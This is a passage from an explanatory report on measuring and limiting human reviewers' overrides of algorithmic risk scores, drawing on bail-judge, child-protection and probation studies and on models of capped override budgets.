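Few benefit offices could test their staff this much. If a caseworker reviews 1,000 files a year and the agency plants 3 percent of them, the caseworker sees 30 test files a year and needs more than three years to reach 100. Planted cases can therefore give a useful estimate for a team long before they can support a judgement about one person. Small samples can also overstate how well a reviewer catches errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding 0.5 to the number of planted errors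 caught and 1 to the total, so a reviewer who catches five out of five scores 92 percent instead of 100.

The agency has to plant right outputs as well as wrong ones, or it can measure only *h* and not *f*. The airport's system could not measure *f* because it projected a weapon in every test. Systems that insert an image of a whole bag can include harmless bags and count the false alarms.

Planted errors can also make *h* look better than it is. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, and planting errors makes errors more common. If a system is wrong in 1 percent of cases and the agency plants wrong outputs in another 3 percent, its reviewers see errors about four times as often as they otherwise would. The errors an agency thinks of planting may also be the ones its reviewers already know to look for.

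### Asking a second official

Another method is to have a second official decide a sample of real cases without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision, because officials who see an earlier answer may go along with it. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer accepted the system's output, since those include the errors the reviewer missed.

Reviewer A accepted 9,336 of the original system's outputs, and 320 of those were wrong. A random audit of 500 would find about 17 misses, but by chance it could easily find 9 or 25. The agency's estimate of *h* could therefore be anywhere from about 51 to 74 percent. A larger sample would narrow this range but would not correct the auditors' own mistakes. In the sample of 500, auditors who wrongly rejected just 5 percent of the correct decisions would report about 24 of them as misses, which is more than the number of real misses.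 The agency therefore needs a third person, or a panel, to settle disagreements between the reviewer and the auditors.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies a similar arrangement for making decisions. A person and an AI system decide independently, and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. If the AI is right 92 percent of the time, each person is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the combination is right about 96 percent of the time. But errors within one office are often related. Two Robodebt officials working separately from the same instructions would both have averaged the income, so their agreement would not have been evidence that the result was correct.

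### Assigning cases and tools at random

Reviewers often handle different kinds of cases, so a comparison of their results may only show who gets the hard ones. If the agency assigns cases at random, each reviewer should get a similar mix over time, and lasting differences in results will mostly be due to the reviewers. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, suggests randomly assigning advisers to students to separate the effect of the advisers' discretion from that of the tool.

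An agency can also randomise which cases include the tool's output. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the Public Safety Assessment's risk score and recommendation in a random half of bail hearings. They showed that this kind of trial can reveal whether the tool reduces errors, even though nobody can count all the errors.

If the trial randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each half, the number who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail, *N*, should be about the same in both. Suppose the judge releases 600 of these people with the score and 580 without it. Then *N* − 600 people had to post bail unnecessarily with the score, and *N* − 580 without it. Nobody knows *N*, but it cancels out when one number is subtracted from the other, so 20 fewer people had to post bail unnecessarily with the score. The agency can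 count the opposite error directly, because the records show which defendants were rearrested after the judge released them.

In the Dane County data, showing the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. This result reflects the value of the advice, but not directly the value of letting the judge reject it. Measuring that requires comparing the judge with the tool deciding alone. The trial can give only a range for this comparison, because nobody knows what people the tool would have released, but the judge did not, would have done if they had been released. The range is narrower when the judge and the tool agree more often.

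### Comparing at the same release rate

Judges and algorithms are also hard to compare because they may accept different amounts of risk. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them rearrested, even if the judge is excellent at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them miss court or are rearrested. We can test the judge's overrides by comparing this group with the 700 defendants the algorithm scored as lowest risk. If 119 of those would have missed court or been rearrested, the overrides led to 21 more failures without releasing any more people. If 140 would have, the overrides made no difference to accuracy. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm, but releases more or fewer of them, will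 always match it on this test.

The 119 is hard to find because the judge detained some of the 700 people the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimate it by comparing judges, to whom the court assigned cases more or less at random. Among defendants below a given score, the strictest judges release some and the most lenient release nearly all. The researchers follow the trend in failure rates from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate what would happen if everyone below that score went free. They repeat this for many scores to get an estimate that matches each judge's release rate.

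Most judges did worse than the algorithm, but a minority did better. The method needs many judges with similar caseloads, and it is most reliable when some of them release almost everyone in the group. An agency with four reviewers would probably do better with planted cases and blind audits.

### Disagreeing about facts and about values

A reviewer who overrides a system may have information the system lacks, such as that a defendant's sister has promised to drive her to court. This is a disagreement about facts, and evidence can show which was right. But a reviewer may also accept the system's prediction and still reject its recommendation, perhaps because jailing a mother of three seems too harsh a response to a one-in-five chance that she will miss a hearing. Data on court attendance cannot settle that disagreement, which depends on who has the authority to decide how much risk is worth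 taking.

Comparing judges at the same release rate removes differences in their overall willingness to release, but they may still differ in other values. A judge who cares much more about violence than about missed hearings, for example, might look unskilled on a measure that counts them equally. To check for this, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct and got similar results. It also helped that the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Judges who pass sentence may lawfully pursue several aims, so an algorithm that predicts only reoffending is a poor standard for evaluating their decisions.

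*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which a defendant's age, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. A log that records only the number of overrides cannot be used to distinguish leniency towards the young, which may reflect a defensible view that they are less to blame, from departures that depend on race, which are discrimination.

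Reviewers can also undermine an agency's aims without knowing it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service whose leaders choose an algorithm to recommend who gets training, while caseworkers make the final decision. Even caseworkers who could predict perfectly who would find work might give the places to the people with the best prospects, when the leaders wanted to improve the qualifications of a disadvantaged group. In the paper's experiments, such differences in goals had a significant effect even when the reviewer could change only a limited number of recommendations.

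Giving officials more latitude will not necessarily lead them to apply values that protect the public. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. They were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

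An agency can partly separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values by asking reviewers whether they dispute the system's facts or the weight it gives them. It can test the factual claims against later outcomes. If many reviewers reject the same recommendation because they weigh the facts differently, the agency should decide openly whether to adopt their view as policy, because otherwise each person's outcome will depend on which reviewer gets the file.

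### Reviewers who change during the test

Most of these methods treat a reviewer's habits as fixed, but people may adapt to a tool as they use it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways this could happen. Judges might rely on a tool more when they see it in more of their cases. They might follow it less if it labels so many people high-risk that judges cannot act on every warning, or if they see it make mistakes.

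In one of their models, a judge ignores the tool until it has appeared in more than a certain share of cases, and from then on always follows it. If that share is 60 percent, a trial that shows the tool in half of all cases will find no effect. The agency might then introduce it everywhere, expecting little to change, and find that the judge now follows every recommendation. These models describe what might happen and are not based on observations of judges. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial tested for effects of one case on the next and found none, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect them.

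Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose, a year into a trial, officials who have never had the algorithm decide 80 percent of cases correctly. Those given it that day get 84 percent right, those who have had it all year get 78 percent, and those who lose it that day after a year's use get 76 percent.

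The immediate effect of the tool is then a gain of 4 points, but habituation, the effect of long use, causes a loss of 6. Overall, the tool has made decisions 2 points worse, although a one-day trial would have shown an improvement. The officials who lost the tool are 4 points below those who never had it, which suggests that their skills have declined. So *h* and *f* can change over time even when the system stays the same.

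To measure this, Wang and Baiocchi would give some officials the tool throughout, withhold it from others, and have the rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. This takes more officials than a simple trial, because each comparison uses only some of them. Randomising case by case needs fewer officials but can bias the result, since they may carry habits from cases where they see the tool into cases where they do not.

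Few agencies could run a trial like this every time they update their software. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such testing with checklists covering such things as whether reviewers have been trained and whether they can stop the system. Checklists are cheap, but an agency can tick every box while its reviewers let errors through. The researchers suggest combining the two, with tests where a checklist leaves doubt. An agency that already logs its reviewers' decisions could plant some test cases and audit a random sample of decisions after each major update, saving full trials for decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

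## What happened when judges and child protection workers could override

Researchers have used several of these methods to study American bail judges and child protection workers, who see risk scores and are free to depart from them. In one large city, most judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. In a Colorado county, workers appear to have protected children better when they could see a score, even though they did not follow it closely.

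### Bail judges in one city

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the defendant's risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software turned these scores into a recommendation to release or detain. A 6 for new arrest always produced a recommendation to detain, and about 16 percent of cases fell into that group. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and any warning from a pretrial services officer. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason.

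Judges overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain them. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, judges still overrode more release recommendations (roughly 3,800) than detention recommendations (roughly 3,300). Defendants counted as detained if they stayed in jail because they did not pay the bail the judge had set.

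At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent of the average. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the algorithm while releasing the same number of people would prevent about 300 missed hearings and new offences a year. These figures come from their 2023 working paper; the 90/10 split is the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

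An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. Among the people the judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. Because the judges released 83 percent of defendants, this implies that only about 9 percent of the people they detained would have missed court or faced a new arrest if released. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the true share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all of them. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. Even when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, they found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

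The judges generally made up their minds from the report, before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from the jail and the prosecutor almost never there. The study therefore shows what judges add when they know little more than the algorithm does. Judges who questioned defendants properly might do better.

### What set the better judges apart

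The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. The two groups differed in whether their overrides were right, like Reviewers A and B in the invented example. Judges' experience, gender, race, politics and legal training did not predict how well they did. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

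Luck does not fully explain the differences between judges. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise.

To find out where the better judges' skill came from, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The model shows how the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits to those facts alone. On this test the two groups were almost identical, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than their modelled ones, while the weaker judges' actual decisions were less accurate. Information the algorithm didn't use therefore seems to have helped the better judges and misled the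 others.

The records partly show how the weaker and better judges differed. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, which does predict trouble. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, even though the report had no information on what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often attached conditions that addressed a defendant's problems, such as treatment for drug or alcohol use.

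The weaker judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing the case of someone accused of a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Among all the judges, the fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The rate of missed hearings and new arrests did not improve noticeably as a result.

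In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more accurate ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money when deciding whether to set bail, and less to race. About a third of all judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have among defendants who posed the same risk, and the more accurate judges were generally fairer.

However, the "better" group includes every judge except those the researchers were at least 90 percent sure had done worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably did no better. Most estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to be reliable. A court could therefore learn from such a study that a few of its judges deserve wide latitude, but not which ones.

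### Whether the score changes what judges do

The Dane County trial tested whether a judge decides better with an algorithm's advice than without it, which comparing judges with an algorithm does not show. It found no significant change in accuracy. Imai and colleagues, who published the first analysis in 2023, also found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But the trial evaluated only one judge, and judges in the larger city differed so much that one judge's results are a poor guide to what others would do.

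*Man and machine* similarly concludes from the wider evidence that decision aids have had modest or no effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Among the exceptions are the bail judges in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, who made lenient decisions in marginal cases 30 to 40 percent more often when the algorithm recommended leniency.

In New York City, judges depart from recommendations even more freely. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports on research by the Data Collaborative for Justice at John Jay College. Between 2021 and 2023, the city's assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80 percent of people charged with felonies. Judges followed that recommendation about half the time in nonviolent cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones. The researchers say these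 departures led to unnecessary detention, but agreement rates alone cannot establish that.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect. They cannot visit every family, so staff use the caller's account and the family's records to decide, often within minutes, which reports to investigate.

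Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) tested whether a risk score improves these decisions. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals (the agency's term for such reports). Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed the new referrals and had to agree on what to do. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group.

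The score reflected the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, which ranged from under 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 48 percent at a score of 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services, nearly all of which workers could look up. It did not use the new allegation. It made no recommendation, so workers were not strictly overriding anything. They had full latitude to ignore the score, though their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of cases.

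Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records. This avoids much of the selective labels problem that affects bail research, because a child's hospital visits are recorded whether or not the agency investigated. The agency's own decisions also do not determine what counts as harm.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This evidence is only suggestive, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if the score had no effect. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, which just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

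The largest change was among the children who suffered most. The share of children in the worst 1 percent on the index was 60 percent lower when teams had the score, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. They found no significant change in how often people reported the families again or the agency removed children from home, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

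### How workers gained without following the score

Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer of the hospital visits in the index, which suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators sent by these teams found an injury in about 11 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent without the score. Investigators did not normally know the score, so the higher rate was probably not just the result of looking harder.

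These results make sense because a high score mostly reflects a long history with the agency. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have achieved little. A child with a lower score whose circumstances have suddenly changed could benefit more. Grimon and Mills think workers were considering how much good an investigation would do, whereas the model estimated only the risk.

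The teams' notes offer some support for this. When workers could see the score, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to ask what had changed. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or talked for at least 15 minutes.

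This explanation is less certain than the hospital results. The notes varied in quality, and the researchers chose which groups of words to count. The score itself may also have mattered little, and having to check for one may simply have reminded teams to think about the family's past.

The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, teams were much more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but they investigated the two groups at similar rates when they had it. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The gaps in harm between Black and other children, and between poorer and richer ones, also seemed to narrow, but not significantly in statistical terms. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a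 software problem and corrected.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial shows that the score helped workers, but it did not directly test whether workers made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. That test would have required letting the algorithm decide some cases by itself, which state law did not allow. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result the algorithm could have achieved by selecting the 30 percent of children with the highest scores for investigation, about the same share as workers investigated.

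Suppose workers who don't see the algorithm's scores investigate 30 out of 100 children, and only 10 of those children are among the 30 with the highest scores. The workers' decisions then match the algorithm's for 60 children, 10 investigated under both and 50 under neither. For these 60, the recorded outcome is also the one the algorithm's decision would have led to.

The workers' decisions differ from the algorithm's for the other 40 children. Workers investigated 20 whom the algorithm would not have selected, and Grimon and Mills assume that these children would have been no worse off without a visit. This assumption favors the algorithm, because some of the visits probably prevented harm. The algorithm would have selected the other 20, whom workers did not investigate. For these children, Grimon and Mills subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the harm in the hospital records,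 and they repeat the calculation for a range of benefits.

Children whose teams had the score did better than under this generous estimate, unless a single investigation reduced harm by at least one standard deviation. That is a very large effect, about twice the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children. But the teams' advantage was not statistically significant, so the trial only suggests that they would have done better than the algorithm.

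Grimon and Mills also asked whether the agency should have required an investigation whenever the score was very high. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score, but only about 0.1 above when they had it. A compulsory rule might therefore have helped teams without the score, but there would have been much less for it to correct among teams that had it. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did, without an obvious benefit to their health.

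However, this algorithm was a fairly weak benchmark because it used no information about the allegation. The details of new reports were not on the state's servers, so the developers could not use them. Workers might find it much harder to outperform a system that used the report as well as the family's history.

### Smaller effects in other counties

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found less change in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in the afternoon. This let the researchers compare decisions made with and without the score in about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much decisions changed in the morning with how much they changed in the afternoon, so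 that lasting differences between the two sessions cancel out.

Teams that had access to the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families. When they took up a case, they were more likely to choose a less intrusive assessment. The score had no such effect on higher-risk cases, and its influence faded after the early months. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and workers' own judgement limited its effect.

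Their study examined workers' decisions rather than children's later injuries, so it doesn't contradict the Colorado trial. In Colorado, too, the overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and the improvement came from choosing different families. But the fading effect is a reason to be careful about assuming that the benefits in Colorado would last. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm for children who entered during the first three quarters of their trial, and none for those who entered in the last quarter. They think this is probably because the data ended soon after the last group entered, which left little time for hospital visits.

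A third study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 referrals. Some teams could see a risk score, again from 1 to 20. They paid attention to very high or very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said that it relied too much on the family's past or on particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score led workers to change their decision.

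This could be selective adherence, which means following an output mainly when it agrees with what the reviewer already believed. But the caseworkers' objections were reasonable, since the model worked from past records and they had just read a new allegation. The transcripts don't record what later happened to the children, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Eiermann and colleagues found no sign that workers resisted the tool on principle.

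Looking for changed decisions may also miss some of a score's influence. A team might see a score of 17, ask when someone last visited the family, and only then form a view. The score would have affected the outcome even though nobody changed their mind. The recordings also began soon after the county introduced the tool, when workers were still getting used to it. Even so, these meetings are hard to reconcile with the idea that caseworkers simply defer to a number.

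### Allegheny County's longer record

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016, and much of the early debate about scores in child protection drew on the county's experience. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault displayed some incorrect scores. Staff had generally moved their decisions closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow the incorrect ones, which suggests they could sometimes recognise a bad score from other information. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues argued that the staff's decisions had produced smaller racial disparities than the tool would have produced alone.

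In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the 2022 comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They use referrals from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. About 13.5 percent of the county's population is Black, but more than half of its referrals involve a Black child.

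Before staff had the tool, they were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Differences in risk explained part of this gap, but a 6-point gap remained among referrals with the same score, which the researchers calculated retrospectively. Once staff had the tool, both gaps shrank by about 3 points. The racial gap in how often children entered foster care within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

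Many other things could have changed in the county over those years. For the foster care result, Rittenhouse and colleagues could check for such changes by looking at families facing allegations that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. The tool could not affect the decision to investigate these families, so any change in their outcomes should reflect wider trends. The result was similar after the researchers accounted for those trends.

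They also found that, among both Black and White children, staff missed fewer who were later removed from home and investigated fewer who were not. Counting these cases as mistakes assumes that removal shows an investigation was needed, but removal is itself a decision by officials and a court. If race influences those decisions, it also distorts the measure of error. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to develop the tool, and Vaithianathan helped to develop the one in the Colorado trial, so it would be valuable for researchers without that connection to replicate the results.

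Racial gaps shrank mostly among the highest-risk referrals, for which the software proposes an investigation by default and staff must override it to do otherwise. This limit on their latitude may therefore have contributed as much to the improvement as the information in the score did. Decisions also varied less between staff members after the tool was introduced, which fits that explanation.

### Why the results differ

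The results from bail and child protection differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had an algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, and most of the judges failed the review inequality's basic test because their overrides did more harm than good. Grimon and Mills compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. Both results could be true in the same office, because a score might improve people's decisions and still do better when used alone. In child protection, the evidence on whether workers with a score do better than the score alone leans towards the workers but is inconclusive.

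The two jobs also differ in how closely the prediction matches the decision. The bail algorithm predicts missed hearings and new arrests, the only things those judges may legally consider, so a judge who overrides it has to be better at the same prediction. The child protection score predicts placement in foster care, but workers have to decide whether the current report calls for an investigation. In Colorado, for example, they must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the child's score is low, and they should not investigate an allegation that would not count as abuse or neglect under state law, however high the score. A worker who departs from the score in either case has not made a prediction error.

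Working in teams may help too, but it is probably not essential. The bail judges decided alone, whereas the Colorado workers had to persuade one another, so a colleague could challenge a weak reason for ignoring the score. But the trial did not compare teams with individuals. Larger teams did not reduce harm significantly more than smaller ones, although they did narrow some of the gaps between groups of children. Decisions also seem to have improved in Allegheny County, even though one person makes a recommendation there and a supervisor approves it.

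The most convincing explanation is that the officials knew different things. The bail algorithm already took account of the defendant's age, criminal record and type of charge, so the judge had only a few extra details and a very short hearing to go on. Some judges used those details well, but most were misled by them. Child protection workers knew the allegation itself, which the score left out even though it is often the most important fact in the case.

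Grimon and Mills conclude that it may be essential to leave people with some information that the algorithm lacks, and that giving an algorithm more data is not always better. Their trial doesn't test this, because every team that had a score had the same one, based on limited data that left out the allegation. Withholding the allegation from the model makes the workers' contribution larger, but it could also make the score less accurate. An agency would have to try both arrangements to find out which protects more children.

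## Ways to limit latitude: caps, listed reasons and second signatures

An agency that can't tell which reviewers use their latitude well, like the court in the bail study, will usually limit overrides for everyone. It can cap the number of overrides, restrict the grounds for them, require a written reason or a second signature, or make the result mandatory when a score is extreme. Probation and parole departments have tried most of these limits, and their records give a good idea of how officials act under them.

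### What probation officers do with their overrides

Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to score a person on 15 factors, such as criminal history and drug use. The total places the person in one of four risk levels, which determines how closely officers supervise them. Officers can override the level. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017 and checked whether police arrested them again within two years.

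Officers overrode the tool in 10.6 percent of cases, and about 99 percent of those overrides raised the risk level. The tool had put about 22,000 people in the highest level, which brings the most intensive supervision, and the overrides added about 17,000 more. Police later arrested 16.9 percent of the people added, compared with 18.9 percent of everyone under supervision.

The overrides also made the risk levels less accurate. Suppose we pick two people whose levels officers changed, one who was rearrested and one who was not. The tool's original levels rate the rearrested person as riskier 67 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The officers' adjusted levels do so 56 percent of the time, not much better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

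Studies of other tools mostly agree that overrides make predictions less accurate. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records on 40,539 people in Ontario. Officials overrode the tool in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) also found that the original levels were stronger predictors in Ohio's juvenile system, although the difference was not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which most overrides (144 of 237) instead lowered the risk level, and those overrides reduced accuracy too.

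However, these results do not prove that officers judged people badly. An override changes how closely an officer watches someone, and closer supervision may prevent crime. If it does, people whom officers move up a level will commit fewer offences than they otherwise would have, and the tool's lower rating will look right. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate among overridden people was 15 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But these are the same people sorted in two ways, so the rates would be equal whether or not closer supervision prevented crime.

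A study of parole in Georgia gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people whose risk scores were next to a boundary between supervision levels. Officers overrode the tool's recommendation for about a quarter of them, choosing stricter supervision for 941 and lighter supervision for 1,254. (The paper's summary table swaps these two figures, but its averages fit only this reading.) After stricter overrides, the rate of new arrests within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than when officers followed the tool. After lenient overrides, the rate was not significantly different.

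But the officers chose whom to override, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who received stricter supervision had fewer past arrests for property and drug offences, and the estimated benefit fell from 8 points to 6 when the researchers took criminal history into account. Assamidanov and Powell argue that any remaining bias understates the benefit, because officers would be strict with people they thought dangerous. A department could test this by randomly choosing which of the overrides officers request in borderline cases take effect.

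### Caps on the override rate

A cap lets reviewers override for any reason, but only in a limited share of cases. Developers of risk tools have suggested a maximum of 10 percent, and perhaps only 2 or 3 percent. Cohen and colleagues found no research showing that any of these rates is best. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' draft *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy* treats 10 percent as a warning sign instead of a limit, and an agency whose staff exceed it should look into how they use overrides. Another Minnesota draft puts the figure at 20 percent.

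If an agency can check which outputs were wrong, it can work out an upper limit on overrides from the system's error rate. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers override a share *r* of all cases. Corrections can make up at most *e*, so false overrides, which reverse correct outputs, must make up at least *r* − *e*. If a missed error and a false override are equally bad, review can help only when *e* is greater than *r* − *e*, so *r* must be less than 2*e*. For a system that is wrong 8 percent of the time, an override rate above 16 percent is certain to do more harm than good. If the developers cut the error rate to 1 percent, the limit falls to 2 percent. If a missed error is three times as bad as a false override, the limit is 4*e*.

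An override rate below the limit does not prove good judgement. Reviewer B, in the earlier example, overrode only 6.6 percent of outputs and still increased the number of errors. The federal probation officers' override rate almost exactly matched the developers' 10 percent figure.

A strict cap also encourages officials to work around the system. Cohen and colleagues warn that if officers could not override the risk tool at all, they might adjust their answers to its questions until it produced the level they wanted, or supervise a low-risk person intensively anyway. The log would then show no overrides even though officers were still acting on their own judgement, and the agency would lose the records it needs to assess that judgement.

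### When to save an override

A reviewer under a cap has to think about future cases as well as the present one. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who has *K* overrides for *T* cases. In each case, the official sees how much good an override would do, which may be nothing, and decides whether to use one or save it.

Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit the official can expect from the next *t* cases with *k* overrides left. If *t* cases remain after the present one, using an override now costs the official

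*V*(*t*, *k*) − *V*(*t*, *k* − 1)

in future benefit. The official should use it only if the immediate gain is at least that large. This threshold falls as the remaining cases run out, and it is lower for an official who has more overrides left.

In the simplest case where a cap matters, the system makes one decision in each of two periods, and the official may override only one of them. Suppose an override would be useful half the time, with an average gain of 10 when it is. In the second period, the official has no later decision to save the override for, so will use it if it does any good at all. Saving the override is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, and the official should use it in the first period only for a gain of at least 5.

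How often that happens depends on how the gains are spread around their average. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and larger ones increasingly rare, the chance that a useful override gains more than 5 is exp(−5/10), or about 0.61. An override is useful only half the time, so the official uses it in the first period with probability of about 0.30. This policy yields an average benefit of about 8.0, compared with 7.5 for an official who uses the override at the first useful opportunity.

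If all the gains double, their average becomes 20 and the threshold becomes 10. The chance that a gain exceeds the threshold is exp(−10/20), the same as before, so the official still uses the override in the first period with a probability of about 0.30. Pokharel and colleagues prove this result for any number of periods and overrides and for many common distributions. An agency can therefore learn very little from an override rate about how much good the overrides do. Two offices could have the same rate even if overrides did ten times as much good in one as in the other.

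Officials have more reason to wait when a few overrides gain far more than the rest. If every useful override gained 10, the official would use the override in the first period 50 percent of the time, because no later use could gain more. Suppose instead that nine out of ten useful overrides gain only 2 and the tenth gains 82. The average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but the official now uses the override in the first period only 5 percent of the time, because a gain of 2 isn't worth losing the chance of 82.

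The best use of a capped budget can still treat people unfairly. In the exponential example, the official turns down an override that would gain 4 in the first period but uses one that would gain 1 in the second. The total benefit is higher on average, but the first person is denied an override only because their case came up earlier. An agency that resets its cap every month would create the same problem, since a reviewer with overrides left on the 30th has a reason to use them on minor cases.

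The model also assumes that the official knows the exact gain and never makes a false override. The probation and bail studies suggest that false overrides are a large part of the problem, so a real reviewer would have to consider how likely it is that the apparent gain is mistaken.

### What the St. Louis records show

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offered more support but was scarcer. They used their own judgement rather than a scoring tool, and had no official recommendation to override. So the researchers trained a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household to identify the caseworkers' usual practice, and counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override. By this measure,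 about 21 percent of placements were overrides.

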